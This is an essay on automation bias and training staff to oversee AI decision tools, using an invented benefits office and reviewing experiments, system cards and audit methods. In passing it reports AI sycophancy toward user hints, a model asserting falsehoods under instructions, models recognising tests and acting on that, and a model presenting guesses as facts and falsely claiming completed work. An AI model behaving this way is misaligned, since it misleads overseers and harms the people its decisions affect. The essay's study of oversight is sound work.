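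For the last fault in the test, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair. Those who had experienced missed alarms did no better than the rest. Bahner and colleagues describe the reverse pattern in an earlier experiment from the same research group, in which trainees who had experienced false diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported no problem. By analogy, a caseworker who has practised spotting invented jobs in summaries may be no better at noticing when a summary leaves out a letter.

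Judging reviewers by which documents they open can be misleading. A fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong, so a log would have recorded a complete check.

Experiencing failures might work where a warning does not, partly because a warning competes with what people see for themselves. After nine correct alarms, a student has seen the alarm work nine times and has only an instructor's word that it can fail. A missed alarm during practice lets the student see that failure directly. Practice also builds the habit of checking without a prompt. While the aid reported nothing wrong, the students who had experienced failures requested about 19 pieces of information per minute, compared with 14 in the other group. Someone who misses a planted failure also learns that they can overlook one, which they would probably not have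 believed from a slide.

Experiencing failures can also make people trust a system too little. Bahner and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single failure reduced trust dramatically, and a caseworker who has seen a system fail badly might start to reject its correct recommendations. Their own experiment measured how much students checked, which alarms they missed and whether they followed the false diagnosis, but not whether they rejected correct advice.

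*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects beginners and experts, individuals and teams. It also concluded that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, meaning too little monitoring of an automated system. In the experiments, one of which Manzey had helped to run, training reduced some errors but eliminated none. The review's conclusions sound harsher than these results, but are consistent with them if "prevent" means "eliminate". Training can therefore help an employer reduce errors, but a legislator who expects trained overseers to catch most mistakes will be disappointed.

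### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Unlike a cockpit alarm, a language model produces fluent explanations of its output. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but reports that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most relevant recent trial, conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically, which is far more training than most caseworkers will ever get. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional references.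 Half the physicians saw recommendations without errors, while the other half saw recommendations in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors for three of the six cases.

Other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% in the group given error-free recommendations and 73.3% in the group given flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the scores average all six cases and the groups did equally well on the three without errors, the flawed recommendations lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases they affected. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups chose to use it, according to NEJM Clinician.

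The trial cannot show whether AI training works, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost 40 points instead of 28. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the 28-point gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice, and only the harm is automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that found both effects. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect advice pushed their accuracy well below what they managed without AI advice.

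The trial does show that a large problem remained after 20 hours of training that included lessons on critical evaluation. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters little here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

Training can also have benefits unrelated to catching errors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models help physicians more when paired with AI literacy training. A course could well teach people to make better use of good answers without helping them spot bad ones. An employer who judged the course by average performance with a mostly accurate tool would then see an improvement and might wrongly conclude that staff had become better at overseeing it.

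### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

In a laboratory test in China, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn ligament in 200 knee scans, once with AI and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart. Before the test, they received roughly the training that a sensible employer might give. They learned how accurate the AI was and what its confidence scores meant, saw examples of its correct and incorrect diagnoses, and were told not to rely on it completely, especially when its confidence was low.

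With the AI, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. They still made 290 mistakes with its help. In 132 of these (45.5%), a clinician had been right alone but was wrong after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. The researchers attributed these mistakes to automation bias. Clinicians at every level of expertise made them, but everyone interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them. One said that its mistakes were obvious.

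The figure of 45.5% sounds alarming, partly because the AI had removed so many of the other mistakes. The readings in which it was wrong give a better idea of how strong the bias was:

| Clinician without AI | Clinician after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis | Share of all 8,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 5.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 1.7% |
| Wrong | Right | 0.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1.3% |

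On these scans, the clinicians were right about 77% of the time alone and 67% of the time with the AI. When they had been right alone and the AI's diagnosis was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer in about one case in four. Some of those switches were probably ordinary inconsistency, since clinicians also switched from wrong to right against the AI's advice. So the researchers' count of 132 probably overstates the bias somewhat.

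The loss was far greater in the mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, the least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The radiologists had first seen ten correct suggestions in a row, included to make the system seem credible, while the knee clinicians had seen examples of the AI's mistakes. The difference can't be confidently attributed to those examples, because the two tests also differed in almost everything else, including the task and how the AI displayed its confidence, and neither had a comparison group with different training.

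Faster reading may partly explain the mistakes on knee scans. With the AI, average reading time fell from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds. It fell from 16.1 to 8.9 seconds for clinicians without specialist training and hardly changed for experts. Hospitals and benefits offices buy such tools in large part to speed up reading, but this leaves less time to notice that the tool is wrong.

### Short lessons and overconfidence

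Few employers will provide 20 hours of training. A short text is more realistic. In 2025, Puppart and Aru gave one group of high school students a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly, while a control group got no text. Both groups then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students adopted wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. Students who had read it also ignored more of the correct recommendations.

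That result should worry anyone who plans to buy an hour of e-learning. Suppose a tool in a benefits office makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. After a course, caseworkers catch 70% of the wrong ones instead of 50%, but they also reject 3% of the correct ones instead of 1%. Wrong decisions rise from about 35 to about 44. Because correct recommendations are so much more common, even a slight increase in needless distrust can outweigh a large improvement in catching errors. The effect may be smaller among caseworkers, who have more at stake and know more about the subject than high school students doing puzzles, but an employer would have to measure it to know.

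AI literacy may also make people too sure of themselves. In a 2026 paper, Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. Participants scored about three points higher than people who had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. This correlation does not show that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident, because confident people may seek out new technology or describe themselves as knowledgeable. But it does make self-assessment questionnaires a less reliable way to find out who needs training, because the people who need it most may rate themselves highest.

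None of the experiments described so far tested training against sycophancy. The cockpit monitor, the spacecraft aid and the knee scanner had no information about what their users believed, and researchers had planted the errors that the physicians in Pakistan saw. The closest evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, in which telling people that an answer came from an AI did not protect them from sycophancy. That result concerns a label, so it is little evidence of what a lesson on sycophancy itself would do.

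Teaching caseworkers to ask neutral questions may still help more than warning them to be suspicious. A warning works only if they recognise flattery in the answer, which they don't need to do if their question gives no hint of the answer they want. It is unclear whether they would remember the lesson when busy.

### The charge of false comfort

Some scholars conclude from results like these that laws requiring human oversight do more harm than good. Ben Green made the best-known version of this argument in 2022, writing that such policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He also argued that they let a government agency adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid responsibility for the harm by pointing to the person who checks it. In the benefits office, the caseworker would take the blame for a refusal that the tool recommended and her quota discouraged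 her from questioning. On this view, a certificate of AI literacy makes things worse, because her employer can say that she should have known better.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". It compares the phrase to greenwashing because it makes a system sound safe without specifying who checks what, when, and with what effect. The paper adds that the metaphor fits poorly. In a robot's control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back, so a person in the loop controls something. A decision about a claimant has no such return path, so the person in the loop may only receive information.

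Wilson and colleagues rely largely on a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together led to losses in decision tasks and gains in tasks that involved creating something. It also tended to hurt performance when the AI was better than the person, and to improve it when the person was better. Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to worse outcomes.

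Vaccaro and colleagues' survey is a reason to ask whether the human check adds anything, but it does not show that better tools produce worse decisions. It compared each pair with the better of the two partners, which is a demanding standard. Suppose a caseworker is right 80% of the time and a tool 85%, and together they reach 88%. The provider then improves the tool to 95%, and together they reach 92%. The pair now counts as a loss because it does worse than the tool alone, even though fewer claimants receive a wrong decision than before.

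The knee scans are also an exception to the average. The AI was right in about 91% of readings, the clinicians alone in 87.2%, and the clinicians with the AI in 96.4%. The clinicians corrected or resisted about two thirds of the AI's wrong diagnoses and accepted nearly all of its right ones. Human oversight can therefore work in a decision task, at least when the overseers are doctors, the AI shows how confident it is, and someone has told them what its mistakes look like. Green proposed that agencies should have to show evidence that oversight works before they rely on it. That demand is still fair, because an office that has not measured its own caseworkers does not know whether they resemble these clinicians or the readers of the mammograms.

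The critics have a stronger argument when they say that training receives too much of the attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and training doesn't change how many tasks a caseworker has. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check. A summary that links each amount to the payslip it came from would make every file easier to check for all caseworkers, including those who paid no attention to the training.

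Organizations also differ in how much they expect people to rely on a machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues contrast the US Army's Patriot missile system, where procedures favoured the automation, with the Navy's AEGIS system, where they favoured human judgement. Both approaches led to harm, in the Navy's case through bias against the automation. Training taught crews their own service's approach, so it could reinforce a bad policy as easily as a good one.

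Design also has limits, particularly when it means adding more warnings. Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and made the alerts more prominent through a software update, without any driver training or certification. Drivers could easily ignore the instructions, and US regulators opened a new investigation four months later.

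### Deciding before the machine does

A more promising design has the caseworker read the file and record her decision before she sees the tool's recommendation, so her initial decision can't be a copy of the tool's. If the two differ, she has to look at the file again.

In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to reduce over-reliance on AI with 199 people who had to make decisions about the nutrition of meals. They compared ordinary AI recommendations that came with explanations to three designs that made people think harder. One required a decision before the recommendation appeared, another made people wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with the explanations, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance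 most, so an employer who chose software by staff satisfaction would tend to pick a design that reduces it less.

In all 132 knee-scan cases attributed to automation bias, the clinician had reached the right answer without the AI. If clinicians had recorded their answers before seeing the AI's, the disagreement would have been visible from the start in each case, which might have prevented some of these errors. Some clinicians would still have deferred to the AI. Clinicians would also have kept most of the AI's benefit, because it could still have corrected them in the 833 readings where it was right and they had been wrong alone.

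In a benefits office, having a caseworker record her own view before she sees the tool's recommendation takes time, because she has to read every file properly, and saving that time may be why the office bought the tool. It could also lead to sycophancy, with the language model agreeing with her view if the software passes it on, so the tool should produce its recommendation without access to her view.

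Explanations are a more popular remedy, but they are less reliable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing the AI's reasons does not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. This makes sense for language models, which can argue persuasively for almost anything. A caseworker can test a claim by following a link to the payslip, whereas a paragraph of reasoning mostly gives her more reasons to accept the claim.

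Another option is to withhold advice that is likely to mislead. The knee study identified a range of AI scores in which the advice misled clinicians more often than it corrected them, and estimated that hiding it in that range would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. The estimate was based on existing readings and assumed that clinicians would return to their unaided answers, so it still needs a real test. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) pursue a similar idea in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance*. A second model hides predictions that are probably poor, partly because a system can be less accurate for some groups of patients. The method depends on knowing when the AI is unreliable, and a language model that invents a second job may do so in the same confident tone it uses for everything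 else.

These designs complement training more than they replace it. A caseworker who doesn't know why she has to decide before seeing the recommendation may type "refuse" on every file to get to it sooner. Explaining automation bias, which reduced errors modestly by itself, gives her a reason to use the design as intended.

### What to teach, and how often

The evidence favours explaining automation bias over ordering people to check. In Skitka's experiment, explaining how people err reduced students' errors of commission (following wrong advice) but not of omission (missing what the system fails to flag), and the order alone had no reliable effect. Training should still explain both, but for omissions it also needs practice or a change in the work itself, such as a checklist of documents that caseworkers open regardless of what the summary mentions. Teaching general facts about how AI works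 has less support, and in Puppart and Aru's experiment it did some harm.

Practice should include each kind of failure that matters in the job, because the students who had experienced missed alarms were no better at resisting false diagnoses. For the benefits office, that means at least one file with an invented fact, one with a missing letter, and one in which the tool changes its answer after a hint. Trainees also need to find out afterwards what they missed, as Bahner and colleagues' students did. The exercise should also include correct summaries, or caseworkers may learn to object every time. Some teachers have started to combine explanation and practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then worked through an exercise with a chatbot.

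Practice with planted failures is the best-supported training format, but the evidence comes from small experiments with older automation, mostly by one research group in Berlin. These experiments don't justify expecting the drop from 80% to 18.2% to recur in an office with a language model.

The experiments give much less guidance on refreshers. The Skitka and Bahner experiments tested people on the same day they were trained, so the results cannot show how long the benefit lasts. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. They found that failures affected behaviour more than experience with a working aid did. This suggests that occasional planted errors might work better than an annual lecture, but the result does not show how often to plant them.

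An annual or monthly schedule is therefore an administrative convention. An office could choose an interval by testing its caseworkers one, three and six months after the course to see when their performance drops. It should also repeat the practice when the supplier replaces the model.

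## How to write a requirement that can be tested

An inspector can't show that anyone has broken a rule such as "staff must be aware of the limitations of AI". A testable requirement names a person, a situation and an action that leaves evidence.

Schnitzer and colleagues used a helpful template when they divided part of the AI Act into single requirements. It comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, an engineering standard, and separates a requirement into a condition, a subject, a modal verb such as "must", an action and a constraint on that action. For a caseworker in the benefits office, the parts could be:

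- Condition: when a fact in the file is in dispute and she asks the tool about it
- Subject: the caseworker
- Modal verb: must
- Action: word the question without stating or hinting at the answer she expects
- Constraint: before she records a decision

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary" training. Two inspectors could easily disagree about what is necessary, but they would usually agree on whether a question in the chat log contains a hint. Schnitzer and colleagues also split any sentence that contains two obligations. This is good practice for drafters because an office could otherwise meet one obligation and claim to have met both.

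### Five steps for the benefits office

The office starts by listing its AI systems and the people who rely on them. It should list each system's functions separately. The benefits tool summarises files, recommends decisions and answers questions in a chat window, but a caseworker can tell the model what they suspect only in the chat window. A single entry for the whole tool could miss this difference. The list should also include people who never log in, such as an appeals officer who reads a printed summary.

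Next, the office lists the known failures of each function and describes them as a user would see them. "The summary mentions a job that appears nowhere in the file" is more useful to a caseworker than "hallucination" because she can check for it. The list should include automation bias and needless distrust, even though these are the user's failures.

The third and fourth steps assign each failure to the roles that must recognise it and state what those people should do. "Be vigilant" describes an attitude, so the office needs verbs like open, compare, ask and record. The result might look like this:

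| Failure | Who must recognise it | Expected behaviour | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary states something that the file doesn't support | Caseworkers, appeals officers | Compare each decisive name, date and amount with its source | Corrections to the summary |
| The summary leaves out a relevant document | Caseworkers, appeals officers | Open every document, whatever the summary mentions | Log of opened documents |
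| The chat window agrees with a hint | Caseworkers | Ask neutrally | Chat log |
| A caseworker approves recommendations out of habit | Caseworkers, team leaders | Record a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation | Time stamps |
| A caseworker rejects correct recommendations out of distrust | Caseworkers, team leaders | Give a reason from the file for each override | Override log |

In the last step, the office decides what counts as evidence and which events require new training. The traces in the table are easy to collect, but they are not enough evidence on their own. Some students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment looked at all the readings they needed and still followed a false diagnosis. The office therefore also needs practice files with planted errors.

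An annual schedule alone is a poor trigger for refresher training because the tool can change at any time. Anthropic released version 5.2 of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November 2026 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), ten weeks after it published its safety report on version 5.1. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists two updates in October 2026 for a single model, GPT-6 Luna. But if the office had to retrain forty caseworkers after every update, it would soon stop complying.

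A two-stage trigger would be more realistic. When the supplier changes the model, a supervisor repeats a short test of the tool, and the office retrains staff only if the results differ in a way that affects their work. A confirmed incident, a new function or a change of role should also trigger training. The contract must oblige the supplier to announce changes, including changes to the standing instructions it gives the model, which may well change when the model does. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's advice to review, and possibly remove, instructions written for older models because they are often too prescriptive for Fable.

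### The three-tier proposal

In August 2026 the European think tank interface published the framework by Velasco and colleagues, which covers much of this process. It sorts workers into tiers by how much they use AI and how consequential that use is, regardless of seniority or technical background. Each tier includes the requirements of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who | What they must understand | Record |
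|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (L0) | Everyone who works for the organization, including contractors | What AI is, which systems the organization uses, and generic risks such as fabricated output, bias and data exposure | Awareness training or an equivalent measure |
| Operational (L1) | People whose role requires them to use AI | The capabilities, limits and failure modes of their systems, how to verify output, how to prompt, when to escalate, and their legal and ethical duties | Training on the specific system, with a written reason that links it to roles and risks |
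| Oversight (L2) | People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | How to monitor the system, recognise malfunction and drift, detect bias, intervene or override, and tell high-risk from prohibited uses | A documented assessment of competence and assignment to oversight, reviewed yearly or when the system changes |

A worker who occasionally uses a chatbot stays in the baseline tier and moves up once the chatbot becomes integral to the job. The caseworkers belong in the oversight tier. The organization lists its systems and users, assigns each person a tier, trains them, records what it did and why, and reviews this when systems or roles change. A company buying training could also use the tiers to specify the training it wants.

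The proposal is most useful for deciding who needs how much training, and less specific about what the training should cover. The operational tier includes "failure modes", but the employer has to work out which ones. The framework mentions neither automation bias nor sycophancy, and the "bias" that overseers must detect appears to be the system's rather than their own.

Sycophancy would fit best in the operational tier, under failure modes and prompting, since anyone who uses a chat window can cause it. It would fit poorly in the oversight tier because a tool that agrees with a caseworker's hunch is not malfunctioning or drifting from its earlier behaviour; it may have worked this way since the office bought it. A drafter who adopts the framework should therefore add sycophancy to the operational tier by name and teach it along with prompting. Otherwise, a lesson on getting better results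 could teach people to include hints in their prompts.

Velasco and colleagues want to delay certificates because nobody has a validated way to measure whether training improves understanding. They cite a 2024 review by Lintner, which found that the validated tests of AI literacy were for students and the general public, that researchers had rarely examined more than the tests' basic validity, and that nobody had tested them across cultures. They also point out that courses don't have to meet a minimum standard, so sellers can profit from courses that look compliant without checking whether people learn, and certificates might reward those courses. They want governments to commission a measurement method first, together with industry, training providers and researchers.

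This is consistent with requiring a competence assessment in the oversight tier, because the assessment doesn't have to do what a certificate does. A certificate has to be informative to a person's next employer, which requires a general and validated test. The benefits office needs to know only whether its own caseworkers catch this tool's errors in the kinds of files they handle, and it can find that out without waiting for a European standard.

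### Where the list of failures can come from

The instructions for use are the obvious place to start, since Article 13 will require providers of high-risk systems to disclose known limitations there, but the instructions may still be vague about how users affect the output. Schnitzer and colleagues derived 40 AI-specific sources of risk from Articles 9 to 15, including automation bias but not sycophancy. They stress that this list is a minimum, because Article 9 leaves it to providers to identify other known and foreseeable risks. The provider of the benefits tool should therefore eventually have a longer list than the one in the instructions, and the office could ask for the relevant part when negotiating the contract.

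A system card is an AI developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines sycophancy as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". To measure it, Anthropic had another AI model run about 4,100 simulated sessions with Mythos 5.1 and a judge model score the transcripts. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less sycophantic overall than its predecessors.

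This result could help a software company choose a model, but a benefits office can't use it to predict how often its tool will confirm a wrong suspicion. Anthropic scored every session on nearly every behaviour, even those unlikely to occur in it, and warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Most sessions were in English, so the result means less to an office that works in Polish. The scenarios were also artificial, and models may notice this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the newer Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's judge model classified 43% of that model's test transcripts as cases where it had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. According to cheema, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

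A developer's own chatbot can also behave differently from a tool that another company builds on the same model. In the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports some weaker responses about self-harm and child safety, and says it largely fixed them by changing the standing instructions on its own website, claude.ai. A benefits tool would run on the software company's instructions instead. Standing instructions can affect honesty too. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier models, but more willing to assert low-harm falsehoods when given standing instructions to do so. An office that checked only the sycophancy score would miss the second finding.

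OpenAI's recent cards are less helpful on this point. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 listed less sycophancy among its significant advances. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on hallucinations and on deceiving users, but the headings of its safety and alignment chapters don't mention sycophancy. Neither do the corresponding headings in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), at least up to its section on deceptive interactions. A test under another heading may cover it, but a training manager at a benefits office is unlikely to find it. Test settings also matter. OpenAI ran its safety tests for an August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning settings, which may not be the ones a benefits tool uses.

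System cards are better as a source of vocabulary. Besides sycophancy, Anthropic scores "input hallucination" (which includes misrepresenting the contents of files), "important omissions", and false claims to have completed a task. Input hallucination describes the invented second job, and important omissions describes the missing letter from the claimant's brother. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from Anthropic's newest card that describes how the model cited literature with "only shallow contextual relevance". That finding comes from a biology exercise, but it suggests a good practice file for caseworkers, in which a recommendation cites a real regulation that doesn't quite apply.

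Incident logs record failures in real work. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), Anthropic examined 886 sessions in which its staff used Mythos 5 and found six recurring patterns of failure. For example, the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. A benefits office can't assume that its tool fails in the same ways, but it can keep a similar log of corrections, complaints and successful appeals. That log won't include errors that nobody noticed.

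The office's own tests fill some of the remaining gap. Suppose a supervisor takes 20 closed files, each with a disputed fact that has since been settled, such as whether a deposit was a loan or income. She asks the tool about each fact in three separate conversations, once neutrally, once with a hint towards the right answer, and once with a hint towards the wrong one. The tool is right in 18 files when she asks neutrally, in all 20 after a correct hint, and in 12 after a wrong hint, so it agrees with 8 of the 20 wrong hints.

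The supervisor can use these rates to advise caseworkers. If a caseworker is 60% sure that the income was hidden and the tool agrees with her, she can justifiably raise her confidence to 79%, which is 0.6 × 1 divided by (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4). If she had received the same answer without mentioning her suspicion in the question, she could justifiably raise it to 93%. Twenty files give only a rough estimate, and the tool may answer differently on another day. But asking sixty questions takes perhaps an afternoon, and seeing their own tool change its answer after a hint may convince caseworkers more than a general warning would.

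### Model clauses at three strengths

The following clauses are illustrations for the invented benefits office, not legal advice or the wording of any existing rule. Annex A is the office's dated list of failures, with an example and the expected behaviour for each.

Inform:

> Before a caseworker first uses the benefits tool, the office must give her the current Annex A. When Annex A changes, the office must give every caseworker the new version within ten working days and point out what changed. The office must record who received each version and when.

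Train:

> Before a caseworker first signs a decision using the benefits tool, she must complete a set of practice files. The set must include at least one example of each failure in Annex A, as well as files in which the tool is right. A trainer must then show her which errors she missed and which correct recommendations she rejected. If a test of the tool shows that a failure has become more common or changed form, the office must repeat the practice for that failure.

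Demonstrate:

> A caseworker may sign decisions made with the help of the benefits tool only after she has shown, on practice files and without reminders, that she (a) asks the tool about a disputed fact without stating or hinting at the answer she expects, (b) checks the documents in the file before she accepts a recommendation, and (c) rejects recommendations that the documents contradict and accepts those they support. Until then, a qualified colleague must read the file and make the decision. The office must allow enough time per file for (a) and (b). It must repeat the assessment once a year and after any event listed in Annex B.

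The "inform" clause is easy to meet and to audit, but the office could comply by sending an email that nobody opens. Even if caseworkers read the annex, Skitka's experiment suggests that they would make only somewhat fewer errors of commission and no fewer errors of omission.

Under the "train" clause, an inspector can check whether the practice files cover the whole annex. A caseworker who misses every planted error still satisfies this clause, as long as someone tells her what she missed. Only the "demonstrate" clause depends on whether she can find the errors. It needs a pass mark, which the office should base on how many errors it is willing to let through and how many files it can test.

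The three strengths correspond roughly to the three tiers. A colleague who occasionally uses a chatbot needs the first, the newsletter writer needs the second if AI is integral to the job, and the caseworkers need the third. An authority could hardly use Article 4 of the AI Act to insist on the third, since organizations don't have to guarantee any individual's level of literacy. Article 26 will offer a better basis for high-risk systems because it requires "necessary competence". An employer can also adopt any of the clauses voluntarily, although in some countries it may first have to consult staff representatives about tests or monitoring chat logs.

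The sentence about time per file may be the most important in the third clause, and the one an office is most likely to delete. A caseworker can pass the assessment when she has 30 minutes for each file, then face a quota that leaves her six minutes. Without that sentence, the clause would shift responsibility for the quota onto her.

### The precedent in aviation

Aviation regulators already require training on named failures. In February 2009, a Colgan Air aircraft approached a stall near Buffalo, New York. When the control column shook to warn the captain, he pulled it back, which made the stall worse, and 50 people died. The US Congress ordered stall and upset training in 2010, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a detailed rule in 2013. Airline pilots must now practise recovering from full stalls, upsets and bounced landings, and flying by hand when the airspeed reading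 is unreliable. They do this in an advanced simulator with an instructor, and repeat most of it every two years.

The rule names the failures, requires people to practise the response and sets a training interval, all of which texts on AI literacy usually omit. It shows that a regulator can write such a list for a whole industry and that companies can follow it. It is weaker evidence that such training saves lives, because airlines and manufacturers made many other safety improvements in the same period.

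Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down when a sensor failed, and did not describe it in the pilots' manual. Regulators had accepted a short computer course for pilots moving from the previous 737. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, the FAA required simulator training on the system before US airlines could fly the aircraft again. The notice clause in a benefits office's contract matters because the office likewise depends on its software company to disclose how the software can fail.

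The comparison with pilots is limited in several ways. A supplier may replace a language model several times a year, while the way a type of aircraft stalls changes little over decades. A stall usually triggers a warning and requires an immediate response, but a summary that omits the brother's letter looks like any other summary. Pilots hold licences, regulators approve their training, and investigators examine crashes, but a wrongful refusal may leave no trace except that the claimant gave up. A pilot also shares the passengers' danger, while the caseworker keeps her income even if the claimant loses theirs.

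A full flight simulator costs millions of dollars, but the benefits office can make an adequate simulator for caseworkers at very little cost by loading a copy of the tool with old or invented files.

### The dispute over prescriptive content

Critics of prescriptive rules worry about cost, especially for small firms. Suppose 40 caseworkers at the benefits office each spend four hours a year on practice files and a supervisor spends 40 hours preparing them, for a total of 200 hours. If the tool saves ten minutes on each of 20,000 files, it frees about 3,300 hours, and the practice uses 6% of them. A firm with three employees and one high-risk hiring tool would use a larger share of the time it saves, because it also has to prepare practice files but makes far fewer decisions.

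Tiers solve part of this problem. A small firm whose staff use AI only occasionally needs just a short briefing, and one whose staff rely on AI for work that isn't high-risk needs training on that system but no competence assessment. The firm with the hiring tool gets no help from tiers and would need ready-made practice files from its supplier, a trade association or a public authority. The supplier could produce them most cheaply, since it knows the tool and has many customers, but it also has a motive to choose errors that are rare or easy to spot. A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing a few files that every supplier must include.

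A list of failures can also go out of date and teach people to expect the wrong ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than the previous version but slightly more likely to give needlessly discouraging or moralising answers. Caseworkers taught only that the tool agrees with everyone would be unprepared for a version that raises baseless objections to a sound decision.

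The usual reply is to separate a short core list from a dated annex. The core could cover invented facts, omissions, agreement with the user and approval out of habit. These failures have persisted across many models, and approval out of habit is older than language models. The annex would cover what changes, such as the model's version, the latest test results and current examples. Schnitzer and colleagues treat their own list of risks this way, calling it "version 0" and expecting updates as standards appear. A dated annex can still go out of date, but anyone can see how old it is, whereas a general duty doesn't show whether an employer is meeting it with slides from 2024.

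The objection about teaching to the list has the best experimental support. Students who had practised with missed alarms were no better at resisting false diagnoses, so a caseworker who practises on four failures may well miss a fifth. But if practice on one failure doesn't carry over to another, the alternative, a general course on "the risks of AI", is even less likely to prepare people for a failure it never mentions.

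A drafter can partly make up for an incomplete list by requiring behaviour that also catches unlisted failures. A caseworker who opens every document will notice some errors that nobody anticipated, such as a summary that combines two claimants with the same surname. The office can also include one unlisted failure in each round of practice to see whether staff find it. The clause should say "at least" before the list, or an employer could argue that it had no duty to teach anything else.

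Prescribing training content is easiest to defend when staff use the same kind of tool every day to make decisions about other people. The failures are then known well enough to list, and hundreds of decision-makers can train on the same practice files. The case is much weaker for a general duty like Article 4, which covers translators, engineers and shop assistants. Under such a duty, a regulator could reasonably prescribe the four core failures and leave the rest to the employer.

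## How to audit staff awareness of failure modes

Auditors can only infer whether a caseworker is aware of automation bias from the courses she took, her quiz answers, the errors she notices and what she signs. The evidence that is easiest to collect is the weakest.

### Five kinds of evidence

This table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

| Evidence | What it proves | How an office or its staff could game it |
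|---|---|---|
| Attendance record | Someone opened the course or sat through it | Play the video in a background window |
| Quiz score | They knew the facts that day | Allow unlimited attempts or pass the answers around |
| Recognition test | They can find an error when told to look for one | Use obvious errors, or the same ones as in the course |
| Override pattern in live work | How often they disagree with the tool | Set a quota for overrides, which staff meet with trivial corrections |
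| Seeded-error test | They catch planted errors during ordinary work | Announce the date or plant files that look unusual |

The US rule requiring federal agencies to assess the operators of high-impact AI would let an agency stop at the second row. The recognition test in the third row is much better because staff have to find the invented job in a summary instead of just agreeing that AI can invent things. But staff taking the test know that something may be wrong, and they don't have that warning during normal work.

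Override patterns come from real decisions, but they rank below seeded-error tests because the right number of overrides depends on how often the tool is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for overseeing AI in software security, therefore compares the override rate with the AI's measured error rate. The benefits office could measure its tool's error rate by having an experienced colleague read a random sample of files without seeing the tool's recommendations. Even if a caseworker's override rate matches the error rate, she may be overriding the wrong recommendations, and only the colleague's reading can show that.

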